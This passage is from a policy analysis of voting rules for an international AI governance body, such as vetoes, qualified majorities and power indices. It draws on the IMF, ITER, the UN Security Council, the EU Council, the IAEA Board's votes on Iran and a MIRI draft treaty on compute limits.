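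If a decision needs 70 votes, A and C together reach only 65, so C's 25 votes can never change a result. Petróczy mentions the real case of Luxembourg, which once had a vote in the council of what is now the EU but no influence on the outcome.

At a threshold of 76 the blocs have equal power again, but they can do much less. There are eight possible combinations of yes votes from three blocs, including the one where none votes yes. Four of them pass a proposal at a threshold of 51, but only one does at 76. Both indices measure how power is divided among the members, but not how much the group can get done.

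The threshold also settles the three test decisions. B and C together have 60 votes for tightening the compute limit and for the emergency halt, so they win both decisions at a threshold of 51 and lose both at 61. A and C have 65 votes for inspecting B's data centre, so they win at 51 and 61 but lose at 70. A would therefore do best with a threshold between 61 and 65, which protects its own laboratories but leaves B's data centre open to inspection. B would want a threshold of at least 66 to block the inspection.

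A government that bargains only over its number of votes can easily misjudge how much power it will have. With the threshold at 51, A could raise its total from 40 to 49 and gain no power, because B and C would still have 51 between them. Its 50th vote would give it a veto, and its 51st would let it decide everything alone. A bloc can even gain power while losing votes. With the threshold at 70, if the weights changed to 46, 30 and 24, C would have one fewer vote, but A and C could win together. C's Shapley-Shubik index would rise from zero to 1/6. According to research that Petróczy reviews, a proposed change to the IMF's rules cut the voting weight of 38 countries but raised their Banzhaf power. She concludes that negotiators should bargain over the threshold as well as the weights.

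Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Votes would follow members' ownership shares, with 52 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for the eight other founders together. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States would decide them alone and every other member's power index would be zero. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

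Companies could buy some of the remaining shares, but only countries could vote, so the two-thirds requirement might not check the United States. If companies bought the full 23 per cent on offer to non-founders, and the project counted only the shares that countries held, the American share of the votes would rise to 52/77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States could then meet the threshold alone, and only the separate condition on founders would still restrain it.

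### Blocs that rarely vote together

Neither index accounts for what the members want. The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin, and the Shapley-Shubik index treats every order in which members could come to support a proposal as equally likely. These assumptions are implausible for the United States and China.

Suppose A and B each support half of all proposals but vote the same way on only one in ten, while C votes independently of both. At a threshold of 51, C's vote decides the result whenever A and B disagree, which is nine times in ten. A's vote decides it only when B and C disagree, and B's only when A and C disagree, each of which happens half the time. C therefore has the most influence despite having the fewest votes, although both indices give it exactly a third of the power.

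At a threshold of 70, a proposal needs both A and B. If they voted by coin toss, they would both support one proposal in four, but here they both support only one in 20. The indices still assign each of them half the power, although in practice each can do little more than block proposals.

The policy scale in the previous section showed the same weakness. Under a two-of-three majority with equal votes, each bloc had an index of 1/3, but the stable policy was always the one B wanted, because B was in the middle.

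An index that leaves out preferences is still a reasonable check on whether a rule treats members fairly in the long run, because voting rules can last for decades and alliances may change in that time. The two rivals may also disagree less on some subjects, such as warnings about incidents, than on others. But a government deciding whether to join will want to know how often it would lose, which requires guessing who would vote with whom.

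### The American veto in the IMF

In May 2025 the United States had 16.49 per cent of the votes on the IMF's Board of Governors, its highest body, according to Petróczy. Japan had 6.14 per cent, China 6.08 and Germany 5.31. Most decisions need half the votes, but many need 70 or 85 per cent, according to a table from the IMF's legal department. Expelling a member takes 85 per cent, as does amending the founding treaty, which also needs the consent of three-fifths of the members.

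The other 190 members have only 83.51 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block any decision that needs 85 per cent. No other country can do this alone, but Japan, China and Germany could do it together, with 17.53 per cent. Germany, France and Italy have 12.36 per cent. If the EU voted as one, its other members would need to add less than three points to create a second veto.

Any change in members' quotas, which largely determine their votes, also needs 85 per cent, so the United States can block changes that would end its veto. The Congressional Research Service says the United States has let its share fall over time to make room for new members and to reduce its financial commitment, while taking care to keep its veto. The United States could give up almost another 1.5 percentage points without losing the veto. The delayed quota reform would leave the American share unchanged.

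China has much more reason to complain. It produced 17.7 per cent of world output in 2024, about three times its share of the votes. If its votes matched its output, it would have a veto too, and the United States would no longer be the only country that can block alone. China's dissatisfaction with its voting share is widely thought to be one reason it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The United States is not a member of that bank, and China has 26.4 per cent of the votes, enough to block alone any decision that needs more than 73.6 per cent of the votes.

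Petróczy's calculations for the IMF also show a flaw in the Banzhaf index. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the American index is 23.26 per cent, well above the country's share of the votes. At 85 per cent it falls to 2.91 per cent, and Japan, China and Germany have the same index to two decimal places, although the United States has a veto and they do not.

The coin-toss assumption explains this. If 191 governments voted at random, very few coalitions would reach 85 per cent, and most of those would only just reach it, so losing any member with 5 per cent of the votes would defeat almost all of them. In practice, the IMF usually looks for consensus before it acts, so a typical proposal has support well above the threshold. The United States could still block such a proposal alone, but Japan could not.

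Aleskerov and colleagues (2008), whose work Petróczy reviews, tried to include countries' preferences by using political, economic and regional ties to estimate which IMF members were likely to form coalitions. At high thresholds, the group of countries that the Netherlands represented came out more powerful than the United States. That result depends heavily on the estimated coalitions, and AI blocs have no voting record to base such estimates on.

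Petróczy also found that members' power comes closest to their share of the votes at a threshold of 58 or 60 per cent, depending on the measure. At 58 per cent, the American power index would be 16.94 per cent. But the IMF would be less able to act, because only about 26 per cent of possible coalitions could pass a proposal, compared with roughly half under a simple majority.

### ITER, a project that rivals build together

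ITER is an experimental reactor being built in southern France to show that nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, could become a source of power. Its members are the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU, so most of the likely AI blocs already share a technology project.

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires the governing council to be unanimous when it appoints the director-general, sets the total budget, changes how members share the costs, admits a new member or recommends an amendment. The council also needs unanimity to adopt the system of weighted votes. On other matters, such as yearly budgets within the agreed total, members must first try to reach consensus, and they vote by weight only if that fails. Safety and licensing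 decisions also need the consent of the EU as host.

The weights must reflect contributions, but the agreement leaves the exact votes and threshold to the council's rules of procedure. During construction, Europe pays about 45 per cent of the cost and the other six members about 9 per cent each. If votes matched those payments and a simple majority were enough, Europe could win with any one partner, while the others could win without Europe only if all six agreed. Europe's Shapley-Shubik index would be 5/7, or 71 per cent. Europe does not have that advantage on the largest questions, where the others have most to lose, because those decisions require unanimity.

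By December 2003 the ITER partners had reached a stand-off over where to build the fusion reactor, and Canada withdrew from the talks that month, according to the European Commission (2006). They did not settle on the European site until June 2005. Giving one side more votes would not have solved the problem, because the losing side could have stayed out of the project.

The way members contribute then slowed construction. They mostly supply parts instead of cash, and each insisted on making some of the critical ones. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, drawing on The Economist, reports that six of the seven members make pieces of the magnets. ITER scholar Michel Claessens called the resulting division of work "suboptimal". The estimated cost has risen from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars. The original plan was to finish in 2016,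 but full operation is now due in 2039. Fusion at this scale is also extremely difficult, so the division of work explains only part of the delay.

The arrangement has nevertheless survived. Russia continued to supply parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The council, which represents all seven members, met again in June 2026, and the last large component of the reactor's core reached the site that autumn. 24 Kanal's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула* reports that the component took 16 years to make, although assembly of the core was almost half a year ahead of schedule when it arrived. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said that no member's contribution is indispensable but that finding a replacement could cause delays. A member that makes a critical part therefore has some influence whatever its voting weight.

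ITER is good evidence that rivals can build something together for two decades, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to restrain themselves, because members remain free to develop fusion on their own. *Project Update* (2026), from the US ITER project office, says members are pursuing their own fusion investments alongside ITER. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) describes countries including China as competing to commercialise fusion first. Under a training compute limit, members would not have the comparable freedom to train AI models above the limit on their own.

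If a joint AI laboratory had no such limit and divided the work among its members as ITER did, the members' own companies could release several generations of models before the shared one was ready. Each government would then have less reason to keep paying for it.

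## Consensus and the veto

The United States alone can block the IMF's largest decisions, and any ITER member can block the largest decisions of that project. A great power would probably demand at least as much protection in a regime for frontier AI. If its leaders believe that falling behind could make them lose a war, they won't let other governments decide how much computing their laboratories may use. A regime without a veto might therefore not include the United States or China, and a limit on training compute that excluded either country would miss much of the training it was meant to control.

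Consensus also improves compliance, an effect Blake and Payton expect from unanimity. This matters most with a great power, because foreign inspectors can work there only with its permission. NATO requires unanimity, as Forethought notes, and its members provide their forces voluntarily.

The price is a wide gridlock interval, and it usually widens as more members hold a veto.

### A veto for everyone or for a few

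Under consensus, unlike unanimity, a member can let a proposal pass by staying silent, so a government does not have to publicly endorse something it merely tolerates.

A regime can also reserve the veto for a few members. The UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions and authorise the use of force, has 15 members. A proposal needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat it by voting against it. The other ten have no veto, although any seven members can block a proposal by withholding their votes. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a proposal, so among the five the rule works much like consensus.

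In an AI regime with 40 members, a full consensus rule would give every member a veto. A state with no large laboratories could hold up a compute limit to win a concession on something else, or object on behalf of a larger state that did not want to take the blame.

The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva, is the best-known case of a consensus body that stalled. Its members decide everything by consensus, including their programme of work, which they must agree each year. They completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. In 1996 India blocked the text of a treaty banning nuclear tests, and the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, where it passed by 158 votes to three. The Conference did not complete another treaty in the next 25 years.

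It was next supposed to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. Members agreed in May 2009 on a programme that included these negotiations, but Pakistan then prevented them from starting. It argued that a ban on future production would lock in India's larger stock. Bloc B could make the same complaint about a freeze on chips or training, since a freeze benefits whoever is ahead when it begins.

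The consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament let Pakistan alone block talks on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. A majority rule would have let the talks begin, but it would not have removed Pakistan's objection. The UN General Assembly adopted the test-ban treaty after India blocked it in the Conference, but India never signed, and the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. An AI regime could let a majority open negotiations while leaving each bloc free to reject the result.

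### How the Security Council got its veto

In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any council member could block action. The UN's founders had seen this universal veto fail, and the United States had never joined the League. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed at Yalta in February 1945 to give the veto only to the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

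Smaller states opposed the veto at the San Francisco conference later that year, but the great powers kept it. Some opponents said it violated the equality of sovereign states, and that a fixed list of permanent members would make it harder for the UN to adapt as power shifted. The conference's sponsors replied that the permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act because of a decision "in which they had not concurred". Tom Connally, a US senator, told the objectors they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but could also report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft.

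*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes and 265 blocked proposals up to 7 April 2026. Vetoes outnumber blocked proposals because two or three members sometimes veto the same text.

| Permanent member | Vetoes up to 7 April 2026 | Of which since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
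| France | 18 | 0 |

Russia and China each cast at least one more veto in September. These figures understate the veto's effect, because a member can often stop a proposal by threatening to vote against it. They also leave out some negative votes. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a permanent member's vote against a text does not normally count as a veto if the text lacked enough support anyway.

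Permanent members have tended to use the veto most when they expected to be outnumbered. The Soviet Union used it heavily in the UN's first two decades, when most member states leaned towards the West, and the United States did not use it at all. After decolonisation changed the membership, the United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has since cast more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. Even a bloc that expects to win most votes in an AI regime today therefore has reason to want a veto, since it may later be outnumbered.

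How much a veto obstructs also depends on how well its holders get on. Under the same voting rule, vetoes blocked ten texts in the whole of the 1990s, when relations among the five were unusually good, and seven in 2024 alone.

A veto granted when a regime is founded is likely to last. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members, so each permanent member can block an amendment that would remove its veto. France and Britain still have their vetoes, although neither has used one for more than 30 years.

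### A council of two for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has proposed giving the United States and China each a veto over AI. In November 2025 its governance team published a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but accepts that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

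Articles II and IV would limit training much more tightly than the limits in the first test decision.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

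A developer using 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the treaty's lower limit in about a week and its upper limit in about two years. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the treaty would allow. Companies could keep running existing models.

Article III creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a technical body under a director-general. The council sets policy and the budget, appoints the director-general and approves special inspections. All its "proactive" decisions need consensus, so a proposal fails if the two governments disagree. Either government can also veto the technical body's decisions.

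The technical body proposes most changes to definitions and monitoring methods. But if waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the compute limits, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless both governments approve them.

The text leaves unclear whether one government could cancel such a change before the 30 days end. The general veto over the technical body suggests that it could, and the commentary confirms that any council member can veto rapid decisions. If a government can use its veto on the first day, the 30-day rule saves time only when neither government objects. To guarantee the 30 days, negotiators would have to suspend the veto for that period.

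Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, and suggest adding states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. They leave the choice of new members to negotiation and include no separate procedure for admitting them. Changing the council's structure requires an amendment, and amendments need the council's consensus under Article XIV, so the United States and China would presumably both have to agree to each new member.

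Under the present text, every new member would also get a full veto. On the policy scale from earlier, a council of Blocs A and B could not change policies between 2 and 5. Adding Bloc C would widen that range to between 2 and 9. Scher and colleagues want to limit the number of governments whose consent is needed, to keep the agreement flexible. As a halfway step, the council could let other states join its debates and see sensitive information without giving them a vote.

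The EU might find the council's powers hard to accept. Under Article VI, any transfer of chipmaking equipment between treaty members needs the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could stop ASML from shipping a machine to Japan. The council could also amend the treaty without the other members' votes. Those members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

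The commentary offers a way to avoid deciding whose total Taiwan's factories count towards. Taiwan has not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement that also includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Since the council's votes would not depend on chip production, neither government would gain votes from Taiwan's factories.

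### If Washington and Beijing disagree

| Matter | What happens under the draft |
|---|---|
| Raising or lowering a compute limit | The existing limit continues, apart from any urgent 30-day change |
| A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | It does not start |
| Running existing models | This continues at monitored sites, as long as inspectors can verify what the chips are doing |
| Transferring chipmaking equipment | The equipment stays where it is |
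| A special inspection of a suspected site | It does not take place, but routine monitoring and each country's own intelligence work continue |
| Finding a breach and imposing joint penalties | Probably neither happens |
| Using force or sabotage against a suspected project | Any member may act without a prior vote |
| Amending the treaty | The existing text continues |

Because the treaty starts from a ban, deadlock mostly helps whoever wants more restrictions. A government that wanted to allow larger training runs would have to persuade its rival and could not get its way by withholding agreement.

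The limits could still loosen in effect without a vote. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 15 months a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the capability that had required 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, the scale of DeepSeek-R1. To prevent this, the draft also restricts research into better training methods. If progress continued anyway, either government could stop the limit from falling for more than 30 days at a time.

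The inspectors could also veto individual projects. A French laboratory could not begin a medium-sized training run if either the American or the Chinese inspector withheld a signature. The technical body could exempt areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the two governments could veto those exemptions too. Each government would have reason to use its vetoes reasonably, since the other could retaliate against its laboratories. But if relations were bad, they could unintentionally stop all new training above 10²² FLOP.

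Under Article X, a special inspection for a suspected breach needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, but a third country could not refuse one that both powers supported. Even after the council approves an inspection, the inspected government and the government that requested it must both approve the team. Each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year.

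Article XI lets the council find that a member has broken the treaty and then demand more monitoring, take away its AI hardware or call for sanctions. Such a finding presumably counts as a "proactive" decision, although the draft does not define the word. If so, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

Article XII compensates for these vetoes by allowing any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence to sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its hardware, after trying milder measures if there is time. The other members promise not to treat this as aggression. The council reviews the action afterwards, but if the United States or China carried it out, that government could probably veto any criticism. The promise may hold for a strike on a small country, but the United States or China seems unlikely to keep it after the other has bombed one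 of its data centres.

### Whether a veto shields the violator

A bloc might hold a veto over new rules, over findings that a member has broken the rules, or over punishment. Governments have argued most fiercely about the veto over punishment, because a state that can veto its own punishment seems able to break the rules safely.

The United States raised this objection in 1946, at the first attempt to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on a new UN commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage the most dangerous activities and inspect the rest. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch had taken most of this from an earlier American report, but he added a condition on punishment, telling the commission that there must be "no veto to protect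 those who violate their solemn agreements". He did not ask the permanent members to give up their veto on other subjects.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, refused any change to the veto. He also wanted the steps reversed, with atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

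The dispute over punishment was only one reason for the failure. The Soviet Union already had a bomb programme, did not want foreign inspectors, and would have had to trust the United States to disarm later. It might well have refused the plan even with the veto intact. But the demand to give up the veto on punishment gave Moscow another reason to refuse, and it would have gained Washington little. If the Soviet Union had signed and then secretly built a bomb, the other members could have voted to punish it, but they would have had to fight or threaten war to enforce any serious punishment, and they could have done that without a vote.

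Defenders of the veto argue that forcing a punishment on a great power amounts to war. Without a veto, members would be promising to fight a war that many of them would not want when the time came. The veto also lets great powers stop one another from going too far, which may prevent some wars between them.

This reply is convincing about military punishment, but there are many penalties short of war. Members could suspend a bloc's vote, stop selling it chips or withhold its share of joint revenue. Governments can impose most trade penalties alone, as the United States did when it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips. A bloc that keeps a veto over joint punishment therefore avoids only the penalties that depend on a joint decision.

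The objection is much stronger against a veto over findings. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend a panel of experts that was to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. European governments had restored the sanctions in 2025 under a clause that brings them back unless the Security Council stops them. Eleven members voted for the proposal, and Somalia and Pakistan abstained, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

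Britain insisted that the sanctions on Iran remained binding after the veto. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that Russia and China consider them to have ended in October 2025. The two countries had also rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed in April, so the panel had never begun work. A Russian veto in March 2024 had already ended 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea.

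The US representative said the two governments wanted to suppress reports about their own dealings with such states. Russia replied that the panel had no legal basis. China blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and attacking the country during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The General Assembly debated the veto two weeks later, as a 2022 rule requires after almost every veto, but could not overturn it.

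Governments can look for evidence without the Security Council. France said it would study ways to enforce the sanctions, and one possibility is a monitoring team with Germany, Britain and the United States, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel. But outsiders may trust such a team less, because its members would be the accused state's opponents. In an AI regime, a neutral finding would matter most to countries that had to decide whether to stop trading with the owner of a hidden data centre but had no intelligence of their own about it.

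### Which veto a bloc could give up

A bloc could most easily give up its veto over findings, as long as a finding did not authorise anyone to attack it. The IAEA works roughly this way. Its 35-member board decides by majority whether a country has broken its nuclear obligations and can refer the case to the Security Council, where the permanent members can veto any punishment.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, however. The permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and they let the agency inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The majority findings they have accepted have mainly concerned other countries. An AI regime would have to ask the United States and China to accept such findings about themselves.

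A modest step would be to bar an accused member from voting on its own case. The UN Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling the dispute peacefully, though not when the Council votes on sanctions or force. Members have largely neglected this duty, and Security Council Report lists reviving it as a possible reform.

Article XII of the MIRI draft would make it harder for a great power to accept losing a vote on whether a breach occurred. If credible evidence entitles any member to destroy a data centre, an official finding of a breach comes close to permission to attack. A great power would be more willing to accept such a vote if the treaty stated explicitly that the finding created no right to use force.

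A bloc would lose more by giving up its veto over new rules, because a new rule could constrain its laboratories even if they had done nothing wrong. At most, it might accept majority votes on technical matters such as measurement. There is little reason to press a great power to give up its veto over military punishment, since the others could not safely carry out the punishment anyway.

The members would also have to settle in advance which decisions belong in which category. Permanent members of the Security Council have sometimes used a veto to decide whether a question was procedural, and so whether the veto applied to it. The UK government calls this the "double veto". In an AI regime, one bloc might argue that an order to switch off chips during an inspection was meant to preserve evidence, while the owner of the chips argued that it was a punishment. It would help if the treaty listed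 the decisions in each category, and a neutral official could classify any that the list missed.

### The compute limit and the closed data centre

In the first test, Blocs B and C want to cut the training compute limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and A objects. Under consensus the cut fails, and A's laboratory can carry out its planned run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The result would be the same if only A and B held vetoes. C might do better to propose a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which A could accept because it would halve the old limit but still allow the planned run.

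Suppose instead that A and B formed a council on the MIRI model but used the limits from the test rather than those in the draft. The director-general could cut the limit for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. Unless A vetoed the cut immediately, A's laboratory would lose a month before the old limit returned.

Requiring approval for individual runs would help B more. If inspectors from both blocs had to approve every large run below the limit, B could refuse A's run without changing the limit. A could refuse B's runs in return. Each bloc could therefore halt the other's training, even though neither could make the other accept a lower limit.

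In the second test, A and C want to inspect a data centre in Bloc B, and B refuses. Consensus fails completely here because B can block the search for evidence against itself. The MIRI draft has the same weakness when the suspect is a member of its council. If B had already declared the site, inspectors would be monitoring it continuously, though perhaps less closely because of its military work. If the technical body could not verify how the chips were being used, it could demand that B switch them off, but B could veto that too.

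If B, as the accused, had no vote, A and C could approve the inspection. B could still keep inspectors out, and it would be just as worried about military secrets. But by refusing, B would break a procedure it had accepted when it joined, and governments with no evidence of their own would have a clearer reason to side with A and C.

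## Decisions by majority vote

Barring an accused bloc from voting on its own case removes only that bloc's veto, but majority rule removes every veto, so no single bloc can stop a measure that most of the others want. The difference from unanimity is large even when members mostly agree. Suppose each of ten members independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a sensible proposal. The proposal passes about 35 per cent of the time under unanimity (0.9¹⁰), but more than 99 per cent of the time if six votes are enough.

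Smaller states also do better under majority voting than in a council where only the great powers hold vetoes. In such a council, a government without large laboratories can do little more than ask for access to models or a share of the revenue. If its vote might complete a majority, the larger blocs have a reason to offer it something in exchange.

Majority rule also lets a body act on evidence that some members still dispute. The UN's scientific panel on AI has warned that governments waiting for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Under consensus, members have to wait until the last doubter agrees, and that member may have commercial reasons to hold out. A majority can act sooner, though its decision may turn out to be mistaken.

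### One vote for whom?

Suppose a regime has 40 member states. Blocs A and B are one state each, Bloc C is a union of 27, and the other 11 states belong to no bloc. With one vote per state, a majority is 21, so C could decide everything alone if its members voted together, and A and B would therefore refuse to join.

If each bloc has one vote instead, and the 11 remaining states form a Bloc D, a proposal needs three votes out of four. C no longer dominates, but the states inside C and D have less say. Any of them can lose twice, first when its bloc settles a common position and then when the blocs vote.

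A qualified majority requires more than half of the votes, often with a further condition. It is a compromise between counting states equally and weighting them by size, and the EU has the best-developed version.

### The EU's double majority

Ministers from the member states adopt about 80 per cent of EU laws by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, needs the votes of at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of the 27), and those states must have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

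Under the population condition, the states supporting a law must represent about 292 million of the EU's 450 million people. Germany, France and Italy have roughly 84, 69 and 59 million inhabitants, or 47 per cent of the total. If only these three oppose a law, the 24 supporting states represent just 53 per cent, but the law still passes because a blocking minority must include at least four states. If Malta, with about 600,000 people, also opposes the law, it fails.

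Small states can also block a proposal by number. If the 13 smallest vote against it, only 14 remain in favour, one fewer than required, even though the 13 have less than a tenth of the population. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain that the four-state rule is meant to make it harder for large states to block proposals together. When a proposal does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72 per cent, or 20 states.

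Ministers can also delay a vote they are about to lose. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*, opponents who have at least 55 per cent of what they would need to block can ask for a postponement while the Council looks for a solution. Under the population condition, they would need to represent a little over 19 per cent of the EU's inhabitants. The delay gives the majority time to win over some opponents with concessions, but it would be dangerous in an emergency.

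Negotiators could adapt the rule to AI by counting computing power instead of population. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that put the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15 per cent. If supporters needed 65 per cent of that total, the United States could block any proposal alone, because all the other countries combined have only 25 per cent. China could not block a proposal on this condition without American help. If a blocking minority also had to include four members, the United States would need three partners. The United States would therefore probably want the computing condition without the four-member rule, while China would have reason to resist the computing condition altogether.

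The double majority works in the EU largely because outvoted governments have other reasons to comply. National courts apply EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine a government that ignores its judgments. Many members receive large sums from the common budget, and a country that left would lose its automatic access to the common market. Governments also vote on so many laws that losing one vote may matter less to them than the several they expect to win.

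Even with all this, states sometimes fail to comply. In September 2015 the Council outvoted Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic on a plan to share out 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost, but Hungary still took nobody under the plan. In 2020, more than two years after the plan ended, the Court found that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken EU law.

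EU governments keep the veto for matters they consider vital, including tax, most foreign and security policy, the admission of new members and changes to the treaties. Most governments would see a training compute limit or an inspection of a military data centre as a security question, so the EU is a poor precedent for deciding either by majority. It is a better precedent for majority votes on product rules and technical standards.

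### The IAEA Board and Iran

The IAEA's board also decides by majority, but the agency has no comparable body of law to support it, and its members include all the great powers. The outgoing Board of Governors appoints the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, in practice 13, to one-year terms. The General Conference of all member states elects another 22 for two years and tries to balance the regions. The leading nuclear states therefore have near-permanent seats, but none has a veto.

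Each governor on the Board has one vote. A finding of breach, like most decisions, needs only a simple majority of the governors who vote for or against, but the budget and the choice of director-general need two-thirds, as Forethought notes.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in 20 years. Nineteen governors voted for the resolution, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had submitted. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained, according to a Reuters report in the Kyabram Free Press. Two of the 35 did not vote. The 19 votes in favour were 54 per cent of the Board, so the resolution would have narrowly missed a 55 per cent threshold if abstentions had counted as votes against, as they do in the EU.

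The Board found that Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Because the failure to cooperate was itself the breach, the governors did not have to agree on what Iran was hiding.

Other votes on Iran were similarly divided. The counts below come from the Reuters report, USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

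| Vote | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Censured Iran for failing to cooperate with an investigation | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Told Iran to comply fully and account for its enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
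| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the UN Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Support grew slightly after 2025, but part of the Board changes every year, so the later totals do not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

Iran responded to the 2025 finding immediately by announcing a new enrichment site, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack later that month. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. After the November resolution, it cancelled an agreement with the agency on how inspections there would resume. The Board's report to the Security Council in September 2026 made sanctions possible in principle, but Russia and China can veto them.

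Iran's envoy has called the timing of the 2025 attacks proof that the finding's sponsors had a hidden agenda, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. The vote may not have caused the attacks, since UN Geneva's (2025) report on it already mentioned rumours of an impending Israeli attack. But a government that expects to be accused of a breach will notice that the attacks followed the vote, whatever caused them. This gives blocs another reason to demand a treaty clause saying that a finding of breach does not permit anyone to use force.

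With the great powers split, the majority on the Board achieved only a little. It put an official judgement on record and gave later resolutions a basis. Governments that wanted to restrict trade with Iran could cite that judgement instead of relying only on their own intelligence services. But the majority did not get inspectors back into the sites or persuade Russia and China, and it may have made Iran less willing to cooperate. Iran is also not a great power, and the other members would have even less leverage over the United States or China if either were accused.

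### The UN panel that the United States opposed

The UN General Assembly has already outvoted a leading AI power on an AI question. In August 2025 it agreed without a vote to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When it appointed the Panel's 40 experts on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States and with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members did not vote. Russia, China and the United States' European allies voted in favour (Euronews, 2026).

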